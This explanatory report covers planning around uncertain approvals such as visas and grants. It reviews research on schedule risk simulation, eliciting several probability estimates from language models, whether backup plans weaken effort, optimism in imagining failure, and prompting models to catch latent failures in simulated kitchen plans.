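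For its hospital study, GAO interviewed 14 experts and included 20 risks in its simulation. It put the chance of finishing by 20 October 2011 at less than 1%, which meant that the contractual date of 29 August was unrealistic. It expected the government to accept the building between 1 March 2012 (50% confidence) and 17 May 2012 (80% confidence). The government accepted it on 14 December 2011, although GAO had estimated only a 5% to 10% chance of meeting that date. The simulation correctly predicted that the project would miss its official date but probably overestimated the delay. One project can't show whether the method is generally accurate.

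An assistant could try to express its uncertainty by giving several estimates instead of one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this. In the basic version, the model gives five probabilities and a weight for each, and software takes the weighted average. One model answered 2% when asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, which averaged 1.925%.

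Asking for weights along with several estimates can also make the answer worse. Jhang tested requests for several estimates with and without weights, using problems with a known correct probability. Asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that combined a base rate with new evidence, and by 2.05 points on problems that tested the effect of wording. The gap between answers to different wordings grew by 3.88 points. Using or ignoring the weights in the same response changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from changes in the estimates themselves, not from the averaging.

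Five estimates in one response are also not independent, because the model writes each one after seeing the previous ones. A range of 80% to 90% from an assistant may be a single guess with some variation around it. Past decisions are a better source for a range. The EB-1A approval rate, for example, moved between 75% and 32% in seven quarters. Jhang did find that models came close to the correct answer on the base-rate problems when they briefly worked through the arithmetic. A user who has a base rate and some evidence about their own application should ask the assistant to show that calculation instead of asking for more guesses.

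### Whether a fallback weakens effort

People sometimes refuse to make a backup plan because they think it will make them try less hard. Shin and Milkman (2016) found some support for this in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*. In four experiments, participants unscrambled sentences to earn a small reward. Before starting, some had to think of another way to get the same benefit if they failed. For example, people who might win a free energy bar thought about where else on campus they could find free food. The table gives the average number of sentences each group solved.

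| Participants | Reward | No backup plan | Made a backup plan | Other comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Energy bar | 4.48 | 4.21 | None |
| 119 | Skipping a five-minute task | 7.23 | 6.67 | 7.18, after reading easy ways to save time |
| 368 | Skipping a five-minute task | 7.14 | 6.80 | 7.12, after listing uses for spare time |
| 134 | $1 | 3.32 | 2.38 | None |

People who made a backup plan solved 5% to 28% fewer sentences than people who didn't. In the last experiment, they also said they wanted the dollar less. This explained part of the difference, but distraction did not.

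The tasks took minutes and the rewards were tiny, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for someone whose career move depends on a visa. Shin and Milkman also limit their claim to goals that depend on effort. When the result is mostly outside a person's control, they expect a backup plan to do little harm and perhaps to improve decisions. Effort matters a great deal while someone is writing a grant proposal, but it can do little to change the funder's answer after they submit it.

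Who writes the fallback may also matter. In the second experiment, people who read about easy ways to save five minutes did almost as well as those with no backup plan. Shin and Milkman suggest that someone else's list of backups may be less harmful than one's own, though they did not set out to test this. Reading a fallback written by an assistant is more like what those readers did than like inventing one.

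A second set of experiments, reported in Napolitano and Freund's *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*, found no clear harm from having a backup. In one, 204 people took part in a simulated negotiation. Those with a backup plan averaged 4.42 correct answers, against 4.66 for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another, 160 people threw table-tennis balls into a bucket, and some could switch to tennis balls as their backup. Those with the option averaged 3.17 and those without it 3.49, again no clear difference.

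Both gaps are in the same direction as Shin and Milkman's results, so a small effect remains possible. Napolitano and Freund found that people who switched to the backup performed worse than people who had one but stayed with their first plan. Participants chose whether to switch, however, so this doesn't prove that switching caused the lower scores. People who invested more in the backup also tended to switch more. A fixed trigger date may help by giving applicants a reason not to abandon the first route at the first setback.

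In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin advises people to consider waiting to make a backup plan until they have done everything they can for the main goal. An applicant could do this by planning the details of the fallback the day after submitting the application. That is too late if the fallback has an early deadline, like the laboratory's internal award in January.

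Even if the largest effect in the experiments, a 28% reduction, carried over completely, the internal award would still be worth having. The chance of winning the grant would fall from 0.30 to about 0.22, and the laboratory's chance of opening would fall from 60% to 56%. Without the internal award, it would be 27%. The main drawback would be the smaller chance of winning the full grant, which matters more if the laboratory regards the internal award as a poor substitute.

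### Imagining failure

Writing a fallback doesn't necessarily make people more realistic about whether they will need it. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), people described how one of their own tasks might go badly, then predicted when they would finish it. Imagining the bad scenario did not change their predictions or make them more accurate. People considered pessimistic scenarios less plausible than optimistic ones, but even plausible pessimistic scenarios had little effect on their predictions. They did take such scenarios into account when predicting someone else's completion time.

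The experiments concerned finishing times, not approvals, but they suggest two precautions. The planner should estimate the chance of approval from past decisions, because describing a refusal doesn't mean the planner has allowed for it. A colleague should also check the estimate, because people seem to take bad scenarios more seriously when the plan is someone else's.

#### Asking a model to simulate failures

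Language models may benefit more from this kind of exercise. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six models on 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. It checks for latent failures, which are mistakes that don't stop the plan right away but spoil the result later. For example, a model might cut raw chicken and then salad on the same board. Every step works, but the salad is unsafe and no later step can fix it. Resigning from a job before a visa decision is similar, because nothing goes wrong until the consulate refuses the visa.

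The researchers then changed the prompt so that, before each action, the model had to predict what would change, check for problems and revise the action if it found any. The share of GPT-5.4's plans with no errors rose from 13% to 54%. Latent failures per plan fell from 1.11 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.06 to 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewing the finished plan once also helped both models, but left more errors overall than checking at every step.

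Weaker models gained less. Llama 3.3 still made at least one error in every plan, although it made fewer errors per plan.

When GPT-5.4 replanned using ReAct, a method that gave it an update after every action, it almost stopped attempting impossible steps. But its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, because the updates did not reveal hidden damage and the extra actions created more chances to cause it.

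Another experiment tested the parts of the prompt separately. Asking GPT-5.4 only to track the state of the kitchen left latent failures unchanged at 1.13 per plan, while asking it only to check for hazards cut them to 0.55. An assistant that only keeps a list of pending applications may therefore still recommend resigning too early. It probably needs an explicit instruction to look for harm.

Research on AI safety offers similar evidence. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models list possible harms and their consequences before answering, which reduced harmful responses by up to 32% compared with ordinary prompting. The study did not measure the quality of plans.

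A user whose plan depends on approvals could write, "Before each step that is hard to undo, list the approvals I don't have yet and what I would lose if the answer were no." Nobody seems to have tested such an instruction on permits or visas, and it may not work there just because it worked in the simulated kitchen. The kitchen's rules determine what happens when raw chicken touches a board, so a careful model can predict the result. A consulate's decision isn't predictable in the same way, so the model would have to work through both approval and refusal.
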